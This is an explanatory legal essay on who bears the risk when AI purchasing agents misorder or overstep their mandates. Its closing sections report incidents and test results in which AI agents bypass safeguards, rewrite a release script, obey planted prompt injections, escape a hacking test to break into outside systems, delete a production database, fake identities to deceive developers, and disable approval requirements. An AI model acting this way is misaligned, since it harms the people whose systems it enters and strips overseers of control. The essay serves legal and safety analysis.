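The UNCITRAL guide describes attribution as a step that ordinarily comes before a court applies rules on liability. After attributing the order to the firm, a court still has to decide whether the contract is enforceable and, if so, what the firm owes.

The firm may be able to undo an order even if it was undoubtedly the firm's own, just as a person can sometimes undo a contract they signed by mistake. The firm may also have a claim against the vendor of the purchasing agent, a matter the Model Law leaves to other law. But under article 10, the firm cannot excuse a breach of its legal obligations merely by saying it used an automated system.

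The Model Law also has no rule for determining what a user knew or intended when software makes a contract, which matters for the second argument. Rules on mistake and good faith often depend on a party's knowledge or intent, so they raise the same difficulty with software as the test for actual authority. The drafters considered a rule telling courts to infer the user's state of mind from the system's design and the circumstances in which the user put it into operation. They dropped it because national laws vary so much, and left the matter to judges.

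### Errors under US law

Section 10 of UETA covers errors in electronic records, and its official comment uses a similar example, in which a buyer who wants 100 widgets types 1,000. The section would help a human buyer more than it helps the firm.

An individual who makes a mistake while dealing with another party's electronic agent can undo the transaction if the software gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. The individual must promptly tell the other party, take reasonable steps to return what they received, and not have benefited from it. If the firm's manager had typed an extra zero into an automated checkout with no confirmation page, she could probably have used this rule. But the rule covers errors made by individuals, and here the purchasing agent made the error, so the firm lost this protection by delegating the order.

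A separate rule in section 10 applies when the parties have agreed on a security procedure for detecting errors. Suppose the firm and the seller had each agreed to check every order against the firm's headcount. If the firm did so and the seller didn't, the firm could avoid the order, provided the seller's check would have caught the error. Few firms will have made such an agreement.

In all other cases, section 10 refers the parties to their contract and to other law, including the law of mistake. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, one party's mistake can undo a contract if the mistake concerned a basic assumption and had a material adverse effect on that party, and if the other party had reason to know of it. The firm has a good case on each point, since the mistake costs it $432,000 and the seller knew the firm had only 100 employees.

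A firm could not undo a mistaken order if it bore the risk of the mistake. A seller could argue that a firm accepts the risk of a wrong quantity when it lets software place orders with no limit on quantity. That argument is persuasive against a firm that wants to undo an order for 110 seats, but it is much weaker if the seller could see that something had gone wrong.

### Unexpected actions under the Model Law

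Article 8 of the Model Law addresses such cases directly. The drafters made it optional because some of them thought existing law was sufficient and feared that a new rule would interfere with it, while others thought it would be useful in some countries. UNCITRAL starts from the principle that a business using an automated system bears the risk of its output. Article 8 then makes an exception, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. The seller may not rely on the order if both of these conditions hold:

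- the firm could not reasonably have expected the order, and
- the seller knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the firm did not expect it.

#### What the firm could have expected

The first condition is objective, so proving that its manager was astonished does not help the firm. A court would consider the kind of transaction, the parties' earlier dealings and any information the firm had about how the software works. An order for ten seats per employee is hard to explain on any of these grounds. The seller could reply that everyone knows AI agents make mistakes, so the firm should have expected one.

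That reply is too broad, because if a general awareness that software can fail were enough, no user could ever satisfy the first condition and article 8 would have no use. It makes more sense to ask whether the firm could have expected an error of this kind and size. It might have if the agent had ordered ten times too many headsets in March and the firm had changed nothing. The guide also warns that technical information may not be decisive if the user could not readily understand it, so a line about "quantity errors" in the vendor's documentation would probably not defeat the firm's case by itself.

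#### What the seller should have known

A salesperson who reads the order and knows the headcount has good reason to suspect a mistake. She might still believe the order was correct if the firm had told her it was about to hire 900 people or was buying for its subsidiaries. If the purchasing agent invented such an explanation, writing "we are expanding to 1,000 staff this quarter," she would have a better reason to accept the order, although a careful salesperson might still ask someone at the firm.

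The second condition also covers what the seller ought to have known. If the headcount is in the seller's customer records but the program that accepts orders never checks them, a court could find that a reasonable seller would have compared the order with the headcount. Article 8 does not specify who has to prove what the seller ought to have known, so the result may depend on each country's rules of evidence.

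The firm would probably succeed under article 8, though it would not necessarily end up with 100 seats. The article stops the seller from relying on the order but does not authorise a court to change the quantity from 1,000 to 100. If the firm still wants the software, it may have to order again, possibly at a different price.

Suppose the firm should have expected the error, because of the headsets, but the seller knew that the firm hadn't. The first condition of article 8 then fails, so the article does not stop the seller from relying on the order despite knowing about the mistake. The article preserves other law, however, so the firm could still turn to the ordinary rules on mistake.

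### A broader escape for consumers

The European Law Institute's *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants* (2025) announced rules for AI systems that help consumers make contracts. The Institute is a private body that drafts proposals for European law, so these rules bind no one unless a legislature adopts them. Article 22 limits how far an assistant's actions are attributed to the consumer when the assistant deviates from reasonable expectations, according to the summary in the Institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025).

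The Model Law still attributes an unexpected order to the user, who may then have grounds to prevent the seller from relying on it. Article 22 instead limits which orders are attributed to the user. The difference matters most to a seller who had no reason to suspect an error. Article 8 of the Model Law protects that seller, but a rule based only on the consumer's reasonable expectations would not.

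The firm of 100 people cannot use article 22, because the European Law Institute's *ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts* covers only contracts between consumers and businesses. If the same test applied to companies, the firm would have a strong case, since ten seats per employee is far more than anyone would expect. It might even win against a seller that did not know how many people worked there.

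Sophia Tang, a law professor at Wuhan University, questioned at the Institute's webinar whether the rules are fair to traders when an assistant behaves unpredictably. A shop that has shipped goods in good faith would have reason to share her concern. Dirk Staudenmayer of the European Commission praised the rules for adding legal certainty, but warned that some of their obligations might be too rigid and hold back innovation.

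The rules also include a safeguard against unwanted purchases. Under article 6, suppliers of digital assistants must let consumers confirm or object to a contract, or opt out entirely. A consumer who received a message about 1,000 seats would probably object, so nobody would need article 22. The safeguard would work less well for someone who had turned confirmations off.

### Whose knowledge counts when both sides use software

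The rules on mistake become harder to apply if the seller also uses software, because no person on either side then knows anything about the contract when it forms. The best-known decision on this problem is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020).

#### How the trades happened

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and placed most of the orders that kept its market active. On 13 April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that placed those orders. The program could no longer read prices from other exchanges, and orders on Quoine's exchange became scarce.

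B2C2 traded on the exchange with its own software. Maxime Boonen, a director who had written almost all of the software, had included a fallback price for when it found too few orders to calculate a normal price. The fallback was 10 bitcoin for one unit of ether, another cryptocurrency. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin.

On 19 April, the distorted prices caused Quoine's system to flag two customers as possibly unable to repay their loans. It automatically bought ether on their behalf at the best price available, which was B2C2's. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin, compared with roughly 12 bitcoin at the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued it for breach of contract.

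#### The majority's answer

Quoine argued that the trades were invalid because its customers had made a mistake. Under Singapore law, the outcome depended partly on whether B2C2 knew of the mistake. Under equity, a more flexible set of rules, it depended partly on whether B2C2 ought to have known of the mistake and had acted unconscionably.

The majority looked to the programmer's state of mind because both sides had used deterministic software. Such software always gives the same output for the same input, so its actions reflected choices a person had made earlier. The judges asked whether Boonen, when he set the fallback price, knew or should have known that only someone acting under a mistake would accept it, and whether he meant to take advantage of that mistake. They also considered anything he learned up to the moment the contracts formed. A trader who noticed a fault before then and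 left the software running to profit from it could not rely on having been unaware of the fault when he set the software up.

Boonen had set the price mainly to keep the software running and protect B2C2 in unusual conditions. He had not thought in detail about how anyone might come to accept it. The judges therefore rejected the defence of mistake. They also found that the customers' mistake was about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the contracts.

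#### The dissent

Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, thought this approach gave too much weight to what a programmer could foresee. He would have asked what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened. The answer was clear, because Boonen himself had sent an email the next morning with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and would have allowed the trades to be reversed.

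Mance's test seems better suited to known errors, because it does not reward a party for giving little thought to when its software might go wrong. But the majority was reasonably concerned about certainty. Traders had agreed to let their programs make contracts without a final review, and a court that reopens any contract with a surprising price adds that review afterwards. Mance would limit relief to fundamental errors and weigh whether reversal would harm the other party or third parties, which reduces this uncertainty but does not remove it.

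#### The 1,000 seats under each approach

If a salesperson accepted the order, a court could ask what she knew and would not need *Quoine*. If the seller's program accepted it at 2 a.m., a court following the *Quoine* majority would ask whether the people who wrote or ran the program knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken buyer would order ten seats per employee. They might not have known, since some customers buy for contractors or resell what they buy. The buyer would have a better chance of avoiding the contract if a sales manager had seen the order in a queue and let the program accept it anyway.

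The firm would also have to show that it was mistaken about a term of the contract. Quantity is a term, but the seller could argue that the firm's real mistake was trusting its purchasing agent, much as Quoine's customers trusted its exchange. The firm would reply that its agent, unlike the programs in *Quoine*, did not work as intended.

On Mance's approach, a court would ask what a reasonable seller would have concluded from the order and the headcount. The firm would probably win, although its case is less extreme than *Quoine*, where the price was 250 times too high. The firm's order was for ten times too many seats, at a normal price per seat.

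*Quoine* might not apply to AI agents, because the majority relied heavily on the software being deterministic. An AI model may respond differently to the same instruction, and no programmer wrote a rule for how many seats it should order. The developer who trained the model knows nothing about the firm, and the manager who wrote the instruction cannot know exactly how the model will carry it out. The trial judge expected the law to develop further for software that could be said to have "a mind of its own". The Model Law's second condition already lets courts avoid looking for a programmer, because it depends on what the seller could reasonably be expected to have known.

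### Deciding in advance who bears the risk

Companies can settle these questions in their contracts instead of waiting for a court to do so. Quoine tried to reserve the right to cancel trades at "aberrant" prices, but it did so in a separate statement about risks, and the Singapore Court of Appeal held that nothing in the contract allowed it to cancel them. A clearer clause might have prevented the lawsuit.

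*ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains such clauses, drafted in collaboration with UNCITRAL. The May 2026 version is a working draft that the European Law Institute (ELI) has not approved, and the institute's project, *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants*, runs until March 2027. Two companies could put the terms into a contract that governs all their later orders, or a marketplace could impose them on its users.

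The draft makes each company responsible for what its automated system does and lets the parties choose how to treat an "unexpected outcome". It offers three definitions of that phrase, and these can lead to different results for the same order.

| An outcome is unexpected if it | The order for 1,000 seats |
|---|---|
| falls outside the parameters or purposes in the contract | Unexpected if the contract caps orders at 200 seats, but not if it simply covers "software licences" |
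| was not reasonable for the parties to expect | Probably unexpected, given the firm's size |
| deviates from the parameters or objectives the user set, in accordance with the contract | Unexpected if the firm had entered its $50,000 limit in the agent's settings |

The definition based on the user's settings may surprise sellers, who usually cannot see those settings and could lose a sale because of a limit they didn't know about. A seller that agrees to this definition should ask for the limits to appear in the contract, where its own system can check them.

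The parties also have to choose what happens after an unexpected outcome. The user could be released automatically, or only if it promptly tells the other party that it does not want to be bound. Under the second option, the firm would need to read its agent's summaries quickly, because it would have to pay for 1,000 seats if it noticed the error too late.

Another option lets the user either reject or accept the order, again by prompt notice. This is useful if the agent has made an unexpectedly good purchase, but it also lets the user watch the price before deciding. The weakest option lets the user object and ask for a review, but the other party can refuse to release the user from the order, as a seller with a $480,000 order might well do.

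The draft requires each party to follow the contract when setting up its system. If the contract capped orders at 200 seats and the firm forgot to enter the cap, the firm might not be bound by the order but still owe the seller damages for setting up its system incorrectly. The terms bind only the companies that agree to them, so they don't apply to a seller the agent has just found online.

### When a company's chatbot makes a promise

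Cases about chatbots reverse the roles, because a business runs the software and a member of the public relies on it. Even when nobody doubts whose chatbot it was, the result can depend heavily on which legal claim the person brings.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a customer whose grandmother had died asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that customers could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the discount within 90 days. This was wrong and contradicted a page on the airline's own website. The airline refused the discount, and the customer took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

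The tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. This claim succeeds when someone who owes a duty of care carelessly makes a false statement, and another person reasonably relies on it and loses money as a result. The airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a website against another. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. It did not need to decide whether the chatbot was the airline's agent or had changed the terms of the ticket.

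The Hangzhou Internet Court in China reached the opposite result in a case that became public in early 2026. A user had asked an AI application for information about a college and received a wrong answer. When the user objected, the application promised to pay 100,000 yuan if its answer was wrong and suggested suing in that court. The user sued for 9,999 yuan.

The court held that the promise did not bind the company that ran the application. An AI system is not a legal person, so it could not make a binding promise of its own, and the company had not authorised it to make one on the company's behalf. The court also rejected a claim for the wrong answer itself, which required proof of fault, because the company had warned users about errors and taken reasonable measures to reduce them.

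The two decisions can be reconciled despite their different results. Air Canada's chatbot described the airline's fares, as the airline intended it to do, and a customer spent money because of the answer. In the Hangzhou case, the promise of 100,000 yuan was unrelated to the service the company offered, and few people would believe that a company pays that much for a wrong answer about a college. The user also could not show a comparable loss. Under the Model Law, a court could attribute both statements to the companies and still reach both results, because a statement attributed to a company does not necessarily create a debt.

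The courts differ on one point of principle. The tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and asked whether the airline had been careful. The court in Hangzhou asked whether the company had meant to make the promise. If courts applied this intent test strictly to purchasing agents, a firm could escape any contract it had not specifically wanted, and sellers would stop dealing with such agents. The intent test works in the Hangzhou case because the promise had so little to do with the company's business.

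The legal ground for a claim also affects how much the claimant can recover. A seller that enforces the order for 1,000 seats can claim the price or its lost profit. If the seller can sue the firm only for a careless false statement, such as the agent's invented claim that the firm was expanding, it would normally recover only the money it lost by relying on that statement. This loss might be the cost of setting up 900 accounts nobody will use.

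Businesses that deal with consumers must also follow consumer protection law, which can make a misleading statement unlawful even if no contract results. According to official UK guidance, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, the same rules apply whether a business uses AI or human agents.

### Should the user always be bound?

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin give the best-known argument for holding users to a strict standard. In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024), they argue that because AI programs have no intentions, the law should judge what the programs do by objective standards and hold the people and companies that use them responsible. They also argue that nobody should be able to reduce their duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI agent. They mainly discuss matters such as defamation and copyright, but the argument extends naturally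 to contracts.

The rule would make the firm answer for every order the purchasing agent places. The firm chose the software, benefits from its speed and could have capped the number of seats, while the seller can do none of this. Sellers would also know that they could rely on automated orders. If they worried that any such order might later turn out to be "unexpected", they would ask for human confirmation each time, and the agent would lose much of its value.

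The main objection to binding users is that they cannot foresee what an AI agent will do. The manager who asked for one seat per employee could not have predicted 1,000 seats, and even the developer might not be able to explain it afterward. It seems harsh to hold someone to an act they neither chose nor could have anticipated.

This objection is weaker than it looks. An employer cannot predict which mistake a human buyer will make either, and the law still makes it bear many of them. What the firm can foresee is that its agent will sometimes get a quantity wrong, and it can prepare for that with a cap, whatever the cause of the error. An honest seller that knows nothing about the firm has no such opportunity. If one of the two has to bear the loss, the firm is the better choice. (Whether it can pass some of that loss on to the developer is a separate matter.)

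But the case for a strict rule fails when the seller knows, or should know, about the error. The salesperson could have prevented the loss by sending one email to ask, "Did you mean 100?" The firm could also have prevented it by setting a cap, but its carelessness does not justify the seller keeping $432,000 for seats nobody wants. A strict rule would also encourage sellers to stay silent, or to design their sites so that AI agents order too much.

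Ayres and Balkin defend the principle that a firm that uses software should not be treated better than a firm that employs people. This principle also counts against strictness here, because there is no obvious reason to treat the first firm worse. If a human buyer had ordered 1,000 seats without authority, the seller could have relied only on apparent authority. That requires a reasonable belief that the buyer was authorized, which the seller would struggle to prove when it knew the headcount.

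Article 8 is close to the right balance, because it holds users responsible for ordinary errors and protects sellers who had no reason to suspect anything. Its first condition is harder to defend. A seller who knows about an error should not profit from it merely because the user could have foreseen it.

The exception for sellers who should have known may require them to check orders that their systems now accept at once. This should be a small burden for a seller that already holds the relevant information. A program that holds any order for several times as many seats as the customer has employees would delay very few purchases. It would be unreasonable to expect the same check from a seller that would first have to investigate each buyer.

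## How agents read their instructions, and what they do beyond them

The order for 1,000 seats was plainly a mistake. It is often harder to tell whether an agent has made a mistake, because its instructions are not specific enough to settle the question. The firm told its purchasing agent to renew its licences "on the best terms" for at most $50,000 in total, but did not explain what it meant by "best".

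A manager cannot write a complete mandate. She does not know which offers the seller will make, and covering every possibility would take longer than buying the licences herself. She may not know what she prefers until she compares two real offers. Much of what she means also depends on facts she would not think to mention, such as a plan to change products next spring. A human colleague would probably have heard about the plan, but an AI agent has only its instructions, its training and whatever files it can open.

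### Three contracts that could each be "best"

Suppose the seller offers three contracts for the same 100 licences. The first runs for one year and costs $20,000. The second runs for two years at $18,000 a year, and the firm may leave after the first year if it pays a $6,000 fee. The third runs for three years at $16,000 a year, with no right to leave. All three are within the spending limit. The first is cheapest if the firm needs the software for one year, the second if it needs it for two, and the third if it needs it for three.

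| Contract | Cost if the firm needs the software for one year | For two years | For three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | $20,000 | $40,000 | $60,000 |
| Two years, with a paid exit | $24,000 | $36,000 | $56,000 |
| Three years, no exit | $48,000 | $48,000 | $48,000 |

(The figures assume that prices stay the same and that the firm buys one-year contracts once its first contract ends.)

#### Going by the words

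An agent can look for the ordinary meaning of its instruction. This makes its choices fairly easy to predict and check, but here the ordinary meaning leaves the choice open. "Terms" covers length and exit rights as well as price, and "best" doesn't show which matters most. Even if the agent takes "best" to mean "cheapest", it still has to choose between the three-year contract, which has the lowest yearly price, and the one-year contract, which has the lowest total.

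A literal reading can also produce results nobody wants. If the firm has stopped using one of its programs, an agent that reads "our software licences" literally will pay for another year of it.

#### Going by the purpose

An agent can instead work out what the firm is trying to achieve, much as a human buyer with implied authority does. Here, the firm's past purchases would be a reason to choose the one-year contract.

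An agent can justify almost anything by its purpose if it describes that purpose broadly enough. "Keep the design team working" supports a renewal, but the broader purpose "save the firm money" might support cancelling the product and moving everyone to a cheaper one.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on one of the company's most capable models, describes a case in which the model went beyond its instructions. A user asked it to make emergency changes to a program and release them directly from a version nobody had reviewed. A safeguard allowed releases only from the main version, so the model rewrote the release script to make an exception and then tried to use it. OpenAI classed this as serious misbehaviour, of a kind that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. One could argue that the request implied the change, which served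 the user's purpose, but a user can want a release without agreeing to remove a safeguard that blocks it.

#### Asking

The agent can also ask the manager. Asking takes time, and an agent that asked about everything would be of little use. Whether to ask depends on how unsure the agent is and how much harm a wrong guess would do.

Suppose the agent is choosing between the one-year and three-year contracts, and the firm's files suggest a 20% chance that the firm will leave after one year and an 80% chance that it will stay for three. If the agent has to guess, it should take the three-year contract, which costs $48,000 either way, because a series of one-year contracts would cost $52,000 on average. If the agent asks first and the manager knows the answer, the firm pays $20,000 if it will leave after one year and $48,000 if it will stay, or $42,400 on average. Asking therefore saves an average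 of $5,600, which is probably far more than the firm would lose by waiting until nine in the morning. If the chance of leaving were only 1%, asking would save an average of $280, and the agent might reasonably go ahead without it.

The question also has to mention the length of the contract so that she knows what she is deciding, as in "Would you give up the right to leave for three years to save $4,000 a year?"

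### What developers tell their models about scope

Developers write general rules for how their models should handle such gaps. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec tells the assistant to reason about which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's goals, and to ask clarifying questions as appropriate (OpenAI, 2025). This resembles the calculation above, where the choice between the contracts is very sensitive to how long the firm is assumed to stay. The Model Spec also says that when the assistant has understood a task correctly but might carry it out badly, it should limit side effects, express uncertainty and stay within bounds.

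OpenAI explained in March 2026 that when instructions are incomplete, it expects an agent to fill in details on its own rather than ask every time, while carefully controlling its actions in the real world. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list changes made in the Model Spec's August 2026 update, but these concern other matters, such as conversations with teenagers and how to handle false premises.

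Anthropic's equivalent for its Claude models is a document it calls a constitution, written mainly for Claude to read. Anthropic treats the constitution as the final authority on how Claude should behave, and wants all other training and instructions to be consistent with its letter and spirit. Anthropic has also promised to be open about where Claude's behaviour departs from the company's intentions.

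Both companies therefore rely on a model's judgement of what people mean. That is sensible, since a rulebook would have gaps just as a mandate does. But a user cannot tell from the published rules whether the purchasing agent will sign for three years, ask first or choose the shorter contract. OpenAI also gives its deployed agents a more specific confirmation policy that lists when they must stop and get the user's approval, including before some purchases.

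### Misreading a limit, passing it and obeying an outsider

Suppose the purchasing agent spends $75,000. It may have misread its mandate and applied the $50,000 limit to each supplier separately. It may have recorded the limit correctly but exceeded it, perhaps because it could not otherwise finish the renewals. Or it may have followed hidden text on a seller's web page that instructed AI agents to choose the premium plan.

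The firm loses the same money in each case but needs a different remedy. Clearer wording would prevent the misreading but not the other two. If the agent ignored a limit it had understood, the firm needs a control that the agent cannot override. An agent that obeys hidden text has to learn to treat a seller's words as information, not instructions. The cause may also matter in court, because a seller that planted the text could hardly claim it reasonably believed the firm had authorised the purchase.

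#### Tests of known limits

Two of OpenAI's tests begin just after the model has run into a restriction, so ignorance of the limit is unlikely to explain a failure. In one, a second AI model has refused a command as unsafe and told the agent not to try anything similar. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, while Astra did so in none.

The other test uses barriers in the work environment, such as an "access denied" error. Sol looked for another way to finish the task in 64% of runs, and Astra in 19%. OpenAI notes that the stakes were mostly low and that its usual safeguards were off. The tests differ in other ways too, but the gap between 5% and 64% suggests Sol was much more likely to respect an explicit refusal than a bare error message. A firm that relies on an error message to convey a limit should probably also state the limit in words.

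#### Tests of planted instructions

Gray Swan, a company that tests how well AI systems resist attack, tried 1,810 planted instructions on OpenAI's models, aiming to cause harms such as data theft and unauthorised payments. It estimated that at least one of 15 attempts in a scenario would succeed 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% of the time against Sol.

Planted instructions can also come from other software. OpenAI gave its models a browsing task and let them find a simulated message board filled with improper requests, such as to disclose private information. Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI had repeatedly revised this test to provoke such behaviour, so the 52% figure is not an estimate of how often it happens in ordinary work. But a purchasing agent spends much of its time reading text written by sellers, who have a commercial reason to influence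 the agent.

### The record of 2026

AI agents went beyond their tasks in several incidents in 2026. Some happened in ordinary use, but the best-documented ones happened while developers or a government institute were testing the agents' hacking skills.

#### PocketOS

In April, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which runs a software platform for rental businesses. The database held live data that customers relied on, and its deletion caused a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. The company's agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It had misinterpreted a routine task, according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

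Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* reports that the company's founder, Jer Crane, blamed both the agent and his cloud provider, Railway, whose interface wiped the backups along with the database. Landymore, who covered the incident for Futurism, points out that Crane's account relies heavily on the AI's own explanation, which included an admission of guessing. A model can produce a convincing explanation afterward even if it is inaccurate, so misreading is a plausible but unproven cause.

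#### The Medicare portal

In September, the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent accessed both public and non-public files, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The article does not describe the agent's task, so it is unclear whether the agent misread its mandate or ignored a limit, although it is hard to imagine a mandate that could have authorised it to access a government's private files.

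#### Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data, disclosed in July that autonomous AI agents had broken into its systems. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents were its own and had escaped from an internal test of hacking skills. Their task was to solve exercises, and OpenAI says the incident centered on difficult problems from a benchmark called ExploitGym. OpenAI's technical report also documents communication between agents.

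OpenAI then imposed stricter controls on training and testing. It also built a new test from the hardest ExploitGym problems, with a forbidden second route to the answer through the surrounding test equipment. Sol mounted a substantial attack on that route in 55.4% of runs, and Astra did so in none.

#### Four break-ins by Anthropic's models

Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had gained access to outside organisations' real systems during hacking exercises, and it later found a fourth incident, from January. In each exercise, the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target. The prompts stated that the model had no internet access, but a setup error had left the connection open. None of the prompts specified which systems the model could attack.

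Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with the same name as its fictional target. In its written reasoning, it recognised that the company was real but assumed the company was part of the exercise, partly because it could reach the company's systems. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. When Anthropic reran parts of the episode with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. This looks like a reckless misreading of the mandate. It was reckless because the model made almost no attempt to check its assumption.

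Another model, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used a login leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. It repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic at first accepted this explanation but now thinks it gave too much weight to the model's stated beliefs. In reruns, clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. This behavior is closer to knowingly exceeding a limit than to misreading one, although Anthropic's evidence about the model's internal state is weak.

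#### The UK institute's test in July

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident. It asked AI agents to break into a simulated network and retrieve protected data, and gave them real internet access so they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 actions beyond the scope of the test, in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

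In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI stopped every run within an hour of the first alert and has since tightened its controls on internet access.

#### AISI's simulation of GPT-6 Astra

AISI then built a simulation to see whether other models would behave the same way. The task was a difficult hacking exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Other AI models generated all the responses, so no real system was at risk. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking.

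Help Net Security reports that Astra completed an attack on software outside the exercise in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0% for GPT-5.5. Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and posted comments disputing accurate security reviews.

The result is surprising because Astra did better than Sol on nearly all of OpenAI's tests of whether models respect limits. One possible reason is that such an attack takes a lot of skill, so a weaker model may fail to finish it even if it tries. The models may also have noticed that the systems were not real. OpenAI reports that Astra frequently considered this possibility and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. If Astra attacks only when it has correctly concluded that the systems are simulated, the 29.2% figure is much weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. But in earlier incidents, other companies'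 models wrongly described real systems as simulated.

#### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

The day AISI published these results, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* links the decision to the kind of behaviour AISI had found and to the worry that existing safeguards might not be enough for future models.

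After the delay, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November with stricter safeguards than the version AISI had tested, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

### Why agents read their mandates broadly

#### Vague instructions

AISI's simulation provides the clearest evidence that wording matters. When the instructions did not cover internet access, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly, the number fell to 2 of 500, according to OpenAI. (These figures come from OpenAI's report of early September, and one should not compare them directly with the 29.2% that AISI published later.)

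The July incident fits this explanation. The prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but contained no instructions on how they could use the internet, as OpenAI notes. AISI identified this omission as a possible contributing cause. It had not thought such instructions necessary for safety-trained models.

But vague instructions do not explain everything. Astra still attacked in 2 of 500 runs after AISI had closed the gap, and in most runs Sol continued after an "access denied" message. AISI also could not have listed in advance every kind of deception its agents might try, and a human contractor given the same prompt would not have needed to be told not to invent colleagues.

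#### Training that rewards finishing

Developers train agents partly by rewarding them for completing tasks, so an agent may learn to treat a limit as one more obstacle. OpenAI traces most misbehaviour in coding to a mix of eagerness to finish and an overly permissive reading of instructions. The model assumes it may do anything the user has not explicitly and unambiguously prohibited. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. The model extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read workplace messages.

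Agents seem to overstep their instructions more when tasks are difficult. AISI gave some agents a misconfigured prompt that led them to believe they could not succeed within the intended scope, and it thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive solutions. But some agents overstepped even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. Earlier in July, AISI had also reported cheating in all its evaluations of hacking skills.

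There is better evidence that training can reduce overreach than that rewards for finishing tasks cause it. OpenAI penalised cheating and unauthorised actions while training Astra, and Astra then did not take the forbidden route in the ExploitGym test. Anthropic looked in Mythos 5's training for the source of the model's biased reasoning and found no single cause. If the rewards had directly encouraged the bias, one would expect it to increase during training, but it did not. More training on good conduct reduced it.

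#### Permissions wider than the mandate

An agent can act outside its mandate only if some system lets it. The agent at PocketOS was able to delete a live database, and the cloud provider's interface then removed the backups too. Anthropic believes none of its four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated from the internet as intended.

Wide permissions may also affect how an agent reads its mandate. Opus 4.7 treated access to a company's systems as a sign that it was allowed to attack them. A purchasing agent could make the same mistake by taking a marketplace account with no spending cap as evidence that the firm did not mind how much the agent spent.

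Agents sometimes widen permissions on their own initiative. A user asked Astra to set up an hourly helper that would fix failing tests and merge changes to a program under certain conditions. OpenAI found that Astra had enabled every action available in the connected chat, code and task systems, and had turned off the requirement for individual actions to be approved. Narrower permissions would limit the damage from such choices but would not explain why the agent made them.

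### Whether agents ask before they act

OpenAI's workplace tests most closely resemble the purchasing agent's situation. In them, a model works in realistic email, browsing, sales and project-management programs on tasks with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files or accounts, and complicated permissions. Every task can be completed safely. OpenAI ran the tests with and without the confirmation policy and counted how often the model made a transaction without authorisation.

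| Model | Unauthorised transactions without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.5% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 24.6% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.8% | 4.3% |

The three older models were poor at recognising on their own when they needed approval, but did much better with a written rule. Astra gained less from the rule because it already made fewer unapproved transactions without it. These tasks are deliberately difficult, so a firm should not expect its agent to make an unauthorised purchase 4% of the time. It can reasonably expect an instruction such as "ask me before you sign anything longer than a year" to work better than trusting the agent to notice that a contract's length matters.

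Requiring an agent to ask for permission is useful only if the agent waits for a real answer. In AISI's simulation, Astra tried to ask for permission 81% of the time, while Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. Astra received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes took this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that nobody had written the reply. According to OpenAI, Astra went ahead after receiving only automated messages in 27% of cases.

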